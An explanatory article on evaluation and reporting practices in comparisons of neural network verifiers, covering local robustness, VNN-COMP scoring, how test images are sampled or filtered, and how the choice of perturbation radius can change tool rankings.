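# Evaluation and reporting practices in comparisons of neural network verifiers

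## What a comparison of verifiers measures

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network behaves as specified for every input in a given region, or to find an input for which it does not. Verifiers are useful because a change to an image that no person would notice can make a network classify it differently. Testing more images cannot rule out such a change, since the region around even one image contains far more inputs than anyone can test. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) notes that dozens of papers on verification appear every year, and many of them propose new test problems along with a new method. VNN-COMP, held yearly since 2020, runs the tools on a common set of problems. Both the papers and the competition present a table of how many problems each tool solved.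 To interpret that table, readers need to know what a problem is and why a tool may fail to solve one.

### Local robustness

Most comparisons rely heavily on one property, local robustness. Let N be a network that computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score, and let x be an image that it assigns to class t. The network is locally robust at x with perturbation radius ε if

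argmaxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = t for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so each pixel may move up or down by up to ε independently of the others. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition in terms of a margin, the score of class t minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin in the region is above zero.

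In a toy example, an image has two grey pixels, p and q, both at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A network classifies such images as "plain" or "edge". It gives "plain" a fixed score of 0.3 and "edge" the score max(0, p − q) + max(0, q − p), which is the difference in brightness between the pixels. With ε = 0.1, each pixel stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so the difference never exceeds 0.2, the margin never falls below 0.1, and the network is robust. With ε = 0.2, the pixels can reach 0.7 and 0.3, which raises the "edge" score to 0.4 and changes the prediction. The property is true for every radius below 0.15 and false for every radius above it. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, too many for anyone to work out the smallest margin by hand.

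Verifiers also check other properties of the same form, in which a condition on the input must imply a condition on the output. The oldest standard example uses ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier returns one of three verdicts: holds (it has proven the property), violated (it has found a counterexample, an allowed input on which the network breaks the property) or unknown. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) writes them as 1, −1 and 0. Timeouts and crashes count as unknown. Competition reports use "unsat" for holds and "sat" for violated because the problem files describe the counterexample, so "unsat" means that none exists.

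The verdicts differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can run the network on a claimed counterexample and look at the output. There is no comparably simple check for a verdict of "holds", and Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, accordingly call proving safety the greater challenge. The PGD attack (projected gradient descent) searches for a counterexample by moving the image step by step in the direction that lowers the margin. If it finds one, the property is false, but if it finds none, the property may or may not hold.

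A verifier is sound if it never answers "holds" when the property is false, and complete if it decides every instance given enough time. Tools in use vary on both properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes an entrant, SobolBox, that samples inputs and answers "holds" when the sampled outputs look safe; its author calls those answers unsound. Another entrant, SuperSimple, uses a sound but incomplete method. It runs a PGD attack, then one round of bound computation, and stops if neither decides the instance.

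Theoretical soundness also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that some complete methods depend on sophisticated solvers whose heuristics can break soundness. In the report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the team behind the tool PyRAT described it as correct, and as complete for networks built from ReLUs (units that compute max(0, h)). In its 2026 description, the team claimed correctness and floating-point soundness "on CPU", although it entered PyRAT that year on a machine with a GPU.

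### Why a tool runs out of time

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on a network's outputs, layer by layer. The simplest version tracks an interval for each unit. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.1, p − q lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each of the two ReLUs outputs at most 0.2, "edge" scores at most 0.4, and the margin is at least −0.1. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it lets both ReLUs reach their maximum at once, which no image can make them do. A better version, which *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail, uses straight-line bounds instead of intervals. If a ReLU's input h ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, its output never rises above the line u(h − l)/(u − l). Here the two lines are (p − q + 0.2)/2 and (q − p + 0.2)/2. They add up to 0.2 whatever the pixels are, so the margin is at least 0.1, which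 proves the property. This computation resembles an ordinary pass through the network and runs fast on a GPU. In deep networks, though, the slack between line and ReLU builds up, and the final bound is often below zero even though the property is true.

At that point, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into the two cases, and bounds each separately. The crude intervals are now enough for the example. Where p ≥ q, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.1. The other case is symmetric. If a case stays undecided, the verifier splits it again. A network with n undecided ReLUs can need up to 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a trillion for n = 40. A single counterexample ends the search, but a result of "holds" requires a proof in every case. Better bounds and better choices of where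 to split can greatly reduce the number of cases, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential growth in general.

In results from 2026, verifiers that use splitting decided many more ACAS Xu instances than one that doesn't, but splitting still left some problems on larger image classifiers undecided. On the 186 ACAS Xu instances, SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 54 properties and refuted 38, while three tools with branch and bound decided all 186 (139 proofs and 47 counterexamples). For the image classifiers, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran a leading verifier on 60,000 robustness problems with 1,000 seconds for each, and it left 2,994 undecided. On the hardest of the six networks, 14% were undecided.

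### The tools and the competition

Eight tools recur in published comparisons. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses ERAN as an example of an incomplete verifier and Marabou as an example of a complete one. The other descriptions below follow the tool teams' own descriptions in the competition reports.

- α,β-CROWN combines straight-line bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. It won the competition in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026.
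- ERAN encloses all values that a layer can produce in a simpler geometric shape and pushes that shape through the network, a technique called abstract interpretation.
- Marabou is an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic, specialised for networks.
- NeuralSAT adapts clause learning from SAT solvers, which record why one branch failed so as not to repeat the mistake in others.
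- PyRAT works by abstract interpretation with zonotopes (boxes that may be stretched and slanted) and adds branch and bound.
- nnenum computes the reachable outputs of ReLU networks with star sets, shapes that linear constraints cut out, and runs on a CPU.
- NNV, written in MATLAB, also uses star sets and switches between approximate and exact computation.
- CORA, another MATLAB tool, propagates zonotopes in batches on a GPU and splits both inputs and neurons.

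In the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, the teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had from 4 to 40 CPUs and from 16 to 756 GB of memory. Brix and colleagues consider the reported results incomparable for that reason. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool themselves, on rented cloud machines of about equal price. An instance is a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the ranking listed 13 tools. A tool earns points for correct answers and loses many more for wrong ones, and every benchmark counts equally toward the total.

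### From raw runs to a published claim

Challenging Certified Training, a 2026 benchmark, is documented well enough to follow from start to finish. Kaulen built it from the 60,000 problems mentioned above, which pair each of six networks trained to be robust with 10,000 test images. For each network, he drew ten images according to how long α,β-CROWN had needed: two that it decided within 10 seconds, two that took up to 100, three that took up to 1,000, and three that it had not decided. Each network had a set radius: 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, which has larger pictures. A radius of 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The time budget was six hours for 60 instances, an average of six minutes each. Each team chose a machine from the organisers' list and supplied its own settings. The four tools that did best on this benchmark all ran on the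 same type of machine, with one GPU.

The organisers then ran the tools. They checked each submitted counterexample by recomputing the network's output, but they counted a "holds" answer as correct unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 38 instances, proving 27 properties and refuting 11. A new tool called Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. Each solved instance scored ten points and an answer of "unknown" scored zero. The scores were then scaled so that the best tool got 100, which gave α,β-CROWN 100 and Vibecheck 86.8. Over all 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN totalled 2,344.0 and Vibecheck 2,278.6. Ladner and colleagues conclude from totals like these that the best-performing tools are GPU-based bound propagation methods with branch and bound.

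So the claim drawn from the runs depends on eight choices: the images, the radius, the time limit, the machine, the settings, the treatment of unknowns, the check of answers and the score. Some matter more than others for a given table. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave 10 points for a proof and only 1 for a counterexample, and reported that their tool VeriStable ranked at the top of a group of strong competitors. Their rule would not change the order of the leading tools on Kaulen's benchmark. On another 2026 benchmark, with CIFAR-100 images, it would keep α,β-CROWN first but move NNV from sixth place to fourth, past PyRAT and a tool called Bright. This is because NNV proved 93 properties, against 88 for PyRAT and 89 for Bright, but found only 12 counterexamples, against 31 and 33.

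### Three ways to read the table

The narrowest reading of the result is that α,β-CROWN solved more of these 60 instances than any other entrant, with these settings and on these machines. If the answers are correct, this reading only describes what happened in the comparison.

Readers usually also want to know whether the tool would solve more instances of the same kind outside the table. That prediction is only as good as the match between the instances in the table and the ones the reader cares about. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the instances in Kaulen's benchmark but had decided 95% of the full 60,000, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how often the tool succeeds on these networks. Most of that gap must come from the sampling, because problems the tool had failed to decide make up 30% of the sample and 5% of the full set, though the time limits also differed. A tool that leads on one kind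 of problem does not necessarily lead on another. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared verifiers across networks, data sets and radii and found that different tools did well on different problems, with no single best one. In 2026 nnenum finished eleventh overall, yet it was one of seven tools that solved all 62 instances of a benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts. A tool's rank can also change without any change to the tool. The reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same version of NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, when it faced new rivals and a changed set of benchmarks.

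A results table is weak evidence that the winner's algorithm is better, because it compares whole programs, and their results also depend on bugs, tuning and engineering. Agate, which entered in 2026, scored zero after 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Its developer traces part of this to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out the counterexamples, so little can be inferred about its method from the score. Vibecheck, which came second, was built by two developers in two months with an AI coding assistant. They used mostly familiar techniques and a branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". Vibecheck may have placed so high because of that solver or because it combined familiar techniques well, and the ranking doesn't show which.

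In papers, authors run their rivals' tools themselves and choose the settings. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) compares the tool of that name with four others on 300 test cases. It gives each tool a single-core virtual machine, runs Marabou with one thread and switches off nnenum's search for counterexamples. Such settings may be reasonable for comparing proof methods on equal terms, but the resulting curves describe restricted versions of the tools. The same tool name can also cover different algorithms. *SoundnessBench* (2024) evaluates α,β-CROWN twice, once splitting on the network's internal units and once on its inputs.

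Changing one component and leaving the rest of the program alone gives much better evidence about an algorithm. Troxell and colleagues change the test instances instead. They object that it is hard to tell from benchmark outcomes why a verifier succeeds, fails or times out, so they build networks whose robustness they can prove by hand and whose difficulty comes from a known source. In one construction, the ReLUs are paired so that each is undecided on its own but at least one of the two is always active, much like the two units in the pixel example. A verifier that treats the units separately gets loose bounds on these networks, so a timeout at least suggests where to look for the cause.

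## Which test images are verified

MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images. At five minutes per image, a tool could need more than a month to process one of these sets, so most comparisons use a small part of it. A common convention is to take the first hundred images in the data set's stored order and drop those that the network misclassifies. A misclassified image is useless for comparing tools because it is itself a counterexample, so any tool can refute the property by running the network once.

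### The first hundred

Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, describe CIFAR2020, a competition benchmark that follows the convention exactly. To measure the whole field's progress since the previous year, its proposers took two convolutional networks from the 2020 competition and added a larger one. For each network, they went through the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, rejected the misclassified ones and wrote a robustness property for each of the rest. The benchmark did not count toward the ranking.

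Other evaluations use more images when the tools are fast enough. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) presents GPUPoly, a GPU version of the bound propagation in ERAN. The paper evaluates GPUPoly on the full test sets for most networks and on the first 1,000 images for the largest ones, but compares it with DeepPoly, the older CPU version, on only the first 500. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly took a median of 309 seconds per image and GPUPoly 4.54 milliseconds. At those speeds, the 4,615 test images that this network classifies correctly would take DeepPoly more than two weeks and GPUPoly about 21 seconds.

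More recent work often still uses 100 images but draws them at random. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) uses a sample of 100 images for each of 79 networks. In the 2026 competition, the CIFAR-100 benchmark has 100 random images for each of its two networks. The competition reports still use an MNIST classifier with 100 images as their example of a benchmark.

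### The case for a fixed set

A fixed set takes little compute to verify, everyone uses the same images, and a new tool's results can be compared with older ones. The first two advantages don't depend on taking the first images. Any other hundred would take about as much compute on average, and researchers who draw at random can publish the list of images, or the seed (the number that starts the random generator), so that others can repeat the draw.

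Comparability with older tables is a better argument, but it holds only if the network, radius, time limit and machine also match. Even the images differ between networks, because misclassified images are dropped and each network misclassifies different ones. Of the first 500 CIFAR-10 images, 282 remained for one network in the GPUPoly experiments and 226 for another.

The first images may also be easier or harder than the rest. Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on both the first 500 images and the full test set for six networks. The percentages below show how many of the correctly classified images GPUPoly proved robust.

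| Network | First 500 images | All 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×500 | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 6×500 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 56.2% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 59.5% | 61.5% |

The share is lower on the first 500 images for all six networks. This is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the three MNIST networks share one set of images and the three CIFAR-10 networks share another. Still, the six-point gap on the first network is larger than chance would usually produce in a sample of 500. If two tools run on the same images, slightly harder images need not change which tool performs better. The extra difficulty matters more when a paper uses the first few hundred images to estimate how robust a network is.

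A fixed set may also become biased as developers tune their verifiers on it. A verifier has many settings, such as how long to attack before trying a proof and which ReLU to split first. A developer who tests every change on the same hundred images will keep the changes that help on those images. This does less harm than in machine learning, where a model fitted to its test set gives wrong answers on other data, because a proof found with tuned settings is still valid. But the reported results will exaggerate how often, or how fast, the tool finds proofs on other images.

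I̲t is hard to say how large this effect is.

König objects that authors usually evaluate a method on few benchmarks, often ones made for that method, and notes that competition entrants see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their code and settings. The organisers now prevent some of this. According to Kaulen and colleagues, teams in 2025 had to choose their parameters before the final test sets became public. Neither source measures how much tuning to known images raises a score. A direct test would take a tool developed on the first hundred images and also run it on the other 9,900. The GPUPoly figures come closest to this and show no advantage on the early images, although a single round of bound propagation leaves less to tune than branch and bound does.

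Fixed sets become less useful for ranking tools as the tools improve. The ACAS Xu benchmark had the same 186 instances and 116-second limit in both 2021 and 2026. Bak and colleagues print the 2021 log for one instance, on which five tools proved the property and six timed out. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances, so the benchmark can no longer rank those three.

### Random samples

A seeded random sample gives every image the same chance of selection, so the result is an unbiased estimate for the whole test set, and authors can report a confidence interval. Several of the 2021 benchmarks sampled images this way. The ERAN team, for example, drew MNIST images at random until it had 36 correctly classified ones for each of two networks. A benchmark can have far fewer images than instances. Another benchmark, mnistfc, had 90 instances but only 15 images, each combined with three networks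 and two radii.

Even with a seed, authors can try several draws and publish the one that suits their tool. It helps if someone else draws the sample after the tool is finished. The aircraft-parts benchmark includes a script with an adjustable seed, which makes it easy to draw a new sample.

The main drawback is that many random instances don't help to rank the tools. König ran three GPU-based verifiers on 2,500 instances from MNIST networks with ReLUs. All three solved 948 of them, and none solved another 192, so 46% of the instances had no effect on how the tools ranked by number solved. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the figure was 47%.

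### Filtered samples

Benchmark proposers can avoid this waste by removing the images that some fast method can already decide and sampling from the rest. Their choice of method affects which tools do well.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of this kind, cifar10_resnet, in 2021. It used two residual networks (networks with some connections that skip layers). The team randomly selected 48 images for one and 24 for the other, from those that the network classified correctly and on which a PGD attack with 100 steps and five restarts failed. The accuracies that Bak and colleagues list imply that the attack succeeded on 21% of the correctly classified images for one network and 10% for the other. There were practical reasons to exclude these images. The 72 instances, at five minutes each, already filled the competition's six-hour limit, and the rules that year gave only one point for a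 counterexample that a simple attack could find, compared with ten for a proof.

This filter disadvantages tools that are better at finding counterexamples than at proving properties. The extreme case is DNNF, a 2021 entrant that only searches for counterexamples and used PGD to find them. On such a sample, it can score only where its attack succeeds and the proposers' attack failed.

Results from 2026 show how much is at stake. On a benchmark that the developers of CORA proposed, with 180 instances, Ladner and colleagues report these counts for three of the tools:

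| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 126 | 21 | 1,470 |
| NNV | 104 | 0 | 1,040 |
| nnenum | 1 | 21 | 220 |

If the proposers had used SuperSimple's own PGD attack to filter the images, SuperSimple would lose all 126 of its counterexamples, and NNV would probably lose nearly all of its 104, since no tool found more than 127. With the same tools and networks, nnenum would then be level with SuperSimple and well ahead of NNV.

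A filter can also remove images that are easy to verify. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN, a single pass of linear bound propagation, could verify. This puts tools that rely on such bounds without splitting the problem into smaller ones at a disadvantage. SuperSimple proved no properties on this benchmark or on the TinyImageNet benchmark, which has a similar filter, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139, respectively. On a malware benchmark with no such filter in its description, SuperSimple proved 120 properties, one fewer than the best tools. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU and the benchmarks use different networks.

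It is less clear whether the filter helps the team that designed it. α,β-CROWN builds on CROWN, so the filter removes instances that α,β-CROWN would solve almost immediately. If the other verifiers would solve them too, removing them widens α,β-CROWN's lead in percentage terms. But if a verifier that uses another kind of bound would fail on some of them, removing them understates α,β-CROWN's advantage over that verifier.

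The ViT benchmark, which contains two small vision transformers (image classifiers built on the architecture behind language models), uses both filters. The same team excluded images on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded and images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify, then randomly chose 100 of the remaining images for each network. This concentrates the running time on instances that need a stronger method, but the sample no longer resembles the test set. On the two residual networks from 2021, applying both filters with the attack and bounds used there would have left only 28% and 46% of the test images.

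Removing the attackable images also makes it harder to catch a tool that wrongly answers "holds", because few counterexamples remain to expose the error. The ViT proposers warn that their benchmark may miss such errors. For this reason, they kept about 18% of instances with known counterexamples in the CIFAR-100 benchmark.

### Samples stratified by difficulty

König asks for a benchmark that is representative, with difficulty that matches real problems, and diverse, with a wide range of difficulty. Random sampling helps make a benchmark representative. Stratified sampling groups the instances by difficulty and takes a set number from each group, which helps make the benchmark diverse.

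Challenging Certified Training bases its groups on α,β-CROWN's running times, so they reflect what is difficult for that tool. Suppose two tools each decide 95 of every 100 problems but fail on different ones. If three of every ten problems in a sample come from the first tool's failures, the first tool will decide about seven of every ten and the second will decide nine or ten.

In practice the failures of different tools overlap, and the bias can also favour α,β-CROWN. Half of the 60 instances are problems that α,β-CROWN had already decided in 10 to 1,000 seconds, so a rival that times out on many of them loses points to it. We can't tell which bias was larger from α,β-CROWN's lead of five instances over Vibecheck, but the organisers' published results for individual instances could show this.

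Statisticians normally correct for stratification by weighting each group by its size in the full set, but with so few instances per group, the weights become extreme. α,β-CROWN had timed out on 1,433 images for one network and 132 for another, and the sample included three from each. Each sampled timeout would therefore represent 478 images for the first network and 44 for the second.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

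When some test images are excluded, the reported percentage depends on the denominator. For example, suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, a PGD attack succeeds on 10 of those 80, and a verifier proves 60 of the remaining 70 robust. The certified accuracy is 60%, since it counts all 100 images. The same 60 images are 75% of those classified correctly and 86% of those that survived the attack. If the tool also reports the 10 counterexamples, it has "solved" 70 of 80 instances, or 88%, as competition tables use the term.

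The choice of divisor cannot change the order of two tools tested on the same network and images, as long as both tables count the same verdicts, but it can change the order of two networks. Müller and colleagues tested two residual networks, SkipNet18 and ResNet18, on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255. GPUPoly verified 260 of the 321 images that SkipNet18 classified correctly, and 268 of 372 for ResNet18. SkipNet18 therefore has the higher verified share of correctly classified images (81% to 72%), while ResNet18 has the higher share of all 1,000 images (26.8% to 26.0%). When the divisor is the number of correctly classified images, a network can look more robust because it misclassifies images that would have been hard to verify.

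The percentage verified among images that survived an attack is the least stable of these figures, because it also depends on the attack. If a stronger attack broke 5 more of the 100 images in the example, the 60 verified images would make up 92% of the survivors instead of 86%, with no change in the verifier. Authors can avoid the ambiguity by reporting how many images they drew, how many the network classified correctly, how many the attack broke and how many the tool verified.

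## Which perturbation radii are reported

After choosing the images, researchers comparing verifiers choose the perturbation radius, which limits how much each pixel may change. These radii can vary widely. In the 2021 competition that Bak and colleagues describe, the MNIST benchmarks used radii from 0.004 to 0.05, and the CIFAR-10 benchmarks with fixed radii used values from 1/255 to 8/255. A tool that does well at one end of such a range may do badly at the other, but a results table often shows only one or two radii.

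### A point, a curve or an average

For a given tool, network and time limit, let r(x) be the largest radius at which the tool proves image x robust, with r(x) = 0 if the network misclassifies x. The verified share at a radius ε > 0 is

V(ε) = (number of images with r(x) ≥ ε) / (number of images).

Many papers report V at one fixed radius. A paper can also plot V against ε, or report the mean or median of r(x), the largest radius certified for image x. A proof at one radius covers every smaller radius, so the curve never rises as ε grows. The mean equals the area under the curve, and the median is roughly the radius at which the curve falls to 50%.

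Suppose a tool certifies four images up to radii of 0, 1/255, 3/255 and 4/255. Its verified share is 75% at 1/255, 50% at 2/255 and 3/255, and 25% at 4/255, and its mean certified radius is 2/255. A second tool that certifies all four images up to exactly 2/255 has the same mean, but it verifies more images than the first at 2/255 (100% against 50%) and fewer at 3/255 (0% against 50%).

*PROVEN* (2018), an early paper to report certified radii, finds them by binary search. For a small MNIST network, it gives a radius of 0.04394, against 0.02722 for an earlier method called Fast-Lin, an improvement of 61.4%. For a large CIFAR network, the gain was 10–15%. But Fast-Lin's guarantee covers every input in the region, while PROVEN assumes a probability distribution over the inputs and certifies the result with 99.99% confidence. A gain in radius also doesn't show how many more images the method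 would verify at a given ε.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on a single fixed radius. Choosing one requires knowing in advance what perturbation is acceptable, and the result doesn't show whether an image that passes would still pass at a slightly larger radius. They estimated the critical ε, the largest radius at which an image is provably robust, for about 100 images on each of 12 MNIST networks. At ε = 0.012, a common choice, one network was robust on 93% of the correctly classified training images and another on 100%. At ε = 0.04 the order reversed, with the first network robust on 66% and the second on 49%.

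### Where tools differ

The two-pixel network from the first section shows why the radius matters for verifiers too. Interval bounds give a margin of at least 0.3 − 4ε, so they prove robustness for radii below 0.075. Straight-line bounds give a margin of at least 0.3 − 2ε, so they prove it for radii below 0.15. Above 0.15 the network is not robust and no sound method can prove that it is, so a comparison can distinguish the two methods only at radii between 0.075 and 0.15.

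Larger networks behave similarly, although the limits differ from image to image. *FocusBranch* (2026) uses a different kind of radius, the number of pixels that may change by any amount. Its tool, also called FocusBranch, verified 99.8% of instances at three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five. Another tool could hardly do better at three pixels, and the paper plots its comparison with an earlier tool, CoVerD, at five. The paper also reports an overall rate of 87.8% across 3,189 instances, which depends on how many instances it includes at each radius.

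If a table counts counterexamples as solved, the number of solved instances can rise again at large radii even as the verified share falls to zero, because nearly every property is false and a simple attack refutes it. The same radius can therefore test a tool's ability to prove properties on one data set and to find counterexamples on another. König used 0.012 as his main radius because it is larger than 1/255, the smallest radius in the literature, and near the middle of the common values. Among the ReLU network instances that at least one GPU-based tool solved, 94% of the MNIST verdicts were proofs, but 96% of the CIFAR-10 verdicts were counterexamples.

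### Two networks at two radii

The α,β-CROWN team had to deal with this problem in its cifar10_resnet benchmark. It trained both residual networks against perturbations of 2/255, so the obvious choice was to test both at 2/255. Before settling on a radius, the team ran a PGD attack and plain CROWN at two radii. Bak and colleagues give these results, as percentages of all test images:

| Network | Radius | Survived PGD | Proven by CROWN |
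|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B | 1/255 | 62.24% | 57.16% |
| ResNet-2B | 2/255 | 54.82% | 26.88% |
| ResNet-4B | 1/255 | 69.75% | 23.28% |
| ResNet-4B | 2/255 | 61.41% | 0.24% |

The team chose radii of 2/255 for ResNet-2B and 1/255 for ResNet-4B to get what it called an appropriate level of difficulty. At those radii, CROWN proves robustness for about half of the images on which the attack fails for ResNet-2B and a third for ResNet-4B. With the radii swapped, those shares would be 92% and 0.4%. CROWN alone would then probably have solved about 44 of the benchmark's 48 instances for ResNet-2B and none of the 24 for ResNet-4B.

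The table also shows that a single verified share can be a misleading measure of a network. At 2/255, the attack finds no counterexample for 61% of the images on ResNet-4B, a higher share than on ResNet-2B, yet CROWN verifies almost none of them. Much of that gap must come from loose bounds on the deeper network.

### Setting a radius for each image: OVAL21

Even a radius that suits the network will be too easy for some images and too hard for others. The team behind OVAL, a branch-and-bound verifier, objected that fixed radii produce some properties that every tool proves easily and others that none can prove in the usual time. Its 2021 benchmark, OVAL21, therefore gives every image its own radius. The team drew ten correctly classified CIFAR-10 images at random for each of three networks, then took these steps for each image:

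1. A binary search between 0 and 16/255 finds the largest radius at which an attack fails to find a counterexample.
2. A second binary search finds the smallest radius at which a bounding method fails to prove robustness.
3. The smaller of the two results becomes ε_lb and the larger ε_ub.
4. The radius for the benchmark is ε = ε_lb/3 + 2ε_ub/3.

If the bounds fail from 3/255 upward and the attack fails up to 6/255, the formula gives 1/255 + 4/255 = 5/255. At that radius, the bounds are too loose for a proof and the attack finds no counterexample, so a tool needs a better method to decide the instance. The competition report gives the tolerance of both searches as 0.1. That is larger than the whole search range, which ends at about 0.063, so the figure must be a misprint or in other units.

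The share of OVAL21 instances that a tool proves measures only how the tool performs on problems that neither the attack nor the bounds resolved. It is not a certified accuracy at any radius, because the radius differs from image to image.

Both searches used methods found in competing tools. The attack was MI-FGSM, which OVAL runs to look for counterexamples. The bounds were an optimised form of CROWN's linear bounds, which α,β-CROWN uses and OVAL supports as one of several bounding algorithms.

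Such a search directly disadvantages the method it uses. Suppose bounding method P proves the image above up to 3/255, while an unrelated method Q proves it up to 5.5/255. A search with P sets the radius at 5/255, where Q succeeds at once and P fails. On a second image with the same attack limit, P reaches 5.5/255 and Q only 3/255. The search with P sets this radius at about 5.8/255, where both fail. Q gets one quick proof and P gets none, although the methods are equally good across the two images. A search with Q would reverse the result.

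OVAL21 did not necessarily disadvantage α,β-CROWN overall. The search kept the bounds on the inner layers fixed, whereas α,β-CROWN optimises those too, so its first pass is stronger than the one in the search. It can then split whatever remains undecided. A tool whose bounds are weaker than the search's on every image gets no easy instances, while a small fixed radius would have given it some. Finding the net effect would require repeating the search with an unrelated bounding method and checking whether the order of the tools changes.

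### When the curves cross

If one tool's curve lies above another's everywhere, the choice of radius can change the size of its lead but not the ranking. The ranking can change if the curves cross. In this invented example, two tools try to verify 100 images, ten on each of ten networks. Tool B cannot load one network but splits problems more effectively on the other nine. Neither tool verifies any images at 5/255.

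| Radius | Proven by A | Proven by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 92 | 84 |
| 2/255 | 78 | 76 |
| 3/255 | 46 | 58 |
| 4/255 | 12 | 31 |

Tool A ranks first in a paper that reports only 1/255 or 2/255, and tool B ranks first in one that reports only 3/255 or 4/255. If the tools are tested at all four radii and no others, the mean certified radius is 2.28/255 for A and 2.49/255 for B, so B leads. If testing stops at 2/255, the means are 1.70/255 and 1.60/255, and A leads. Reporting a single average therefore doesn't remove the dependence on which radii a paper includes.

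König ran five CPU-based tools at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. On the MNIST networks with ReLUs, Marabou solved far fewer instances than most of the others at small radii but matched or beat them at large ones. At 0.012, Marabou solved 20 instances that no other CPU-based tool solved. Over all nine radii, it solved 784 such instances, more than any of the other four.

This change does not show in the totals. Over all nine radii, VeriNet solved 15,800 MNIST instances, nnenum 15,144 and Marabou 9,457. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the CPU-based tools rank in the same order at 0.012 alone as over all nine radii, and so do the GPU-based tools. The CPU-based tools' results on CIFAR-10 also changed little from one radius to the next. The radius 0.012 was therefore good enough for ranking these tools overall, but it would mislead someone who needed a verifier for large perturbations on MNIST.

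### Selective reporting and calibration

Authors may legitimately use trial runs to calibrate difficulty, looking for a radius at which the problems are neither trivial nor too hard to solve. But trial runs also allow selective reporting, in which authors compare their tool with its rivals at several radii and publish the ones where it looks best. Both practices may produce the same table, so a reader needs to know how the authors chose the radius.

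A stated rule that applies to every network or image is good evidence of calibration, because it leaves little room for choosing radii afterwards. OVAL21 has such a rule. The ResNet benchmark has a looser one, but its proposers published the figures for the radii they rejected. Müller and colleagues give no rule, but explain that they chose "challenging values" that are common in the literature, with larger radii for networks whose training made them more robust. Using larger radii for those networks is sensible, since a small radius would make them too easy to verify, but many values are common in the literature, so the explanation doesn't determine a particular radius.

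For the 2021 competition, teams proposed benchmarks in April and May, before the organisers ran the final tools. The proposers could not pick a radius after seeing the official results, although a team could have tried its own tool and published rival tools in advance. In an ordinary paper, the same authors often choose the radius, run every tool and write the table. A dated plan or a public repository could show whether they chose the radius before seeing the results.

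Results at neighbouring radii are the most direct evidence of whether a paper reported radii selectively. Selective reporting becomes more plausible if a tool's lead shrinks or disappears just outside the published range and the paper gives no reason for stopping there. Independent researchers can run this test when the networks and settings are public. Marabou's results on MNIST show that authors could gain from reporting radii selectively, but they are not evidence that anyone has done so.

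Sometimes authors have a practical reason to leave out larger radii. *FocusBranch* tests two of its networks only at three pixels, because their bounds are already loose at that radius, and notes that earlier papers did the same. The explanation is open and plausible, but the reader doesn't learn how quickly the tool's success falls as the radius grows on those networks, one of which is by far the largest in the paper.

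### Do curves cost too much?

The main objection to publishing curves is the computation required. Bosman and colleagues measured this for their MNIST networks, using 200 possible radii and a limit of one CPU hour per query. Binary search took an average of about 12 queries and 10,000 to 13,000 CPU seconds (roughly three hours) per image. At the lower figure, running one verifier on their 1,147 training instances would take about 135 days on one core, and comparing five would take several times as long. For their CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, they found that complete verification took too much computation to give dependable distributions.

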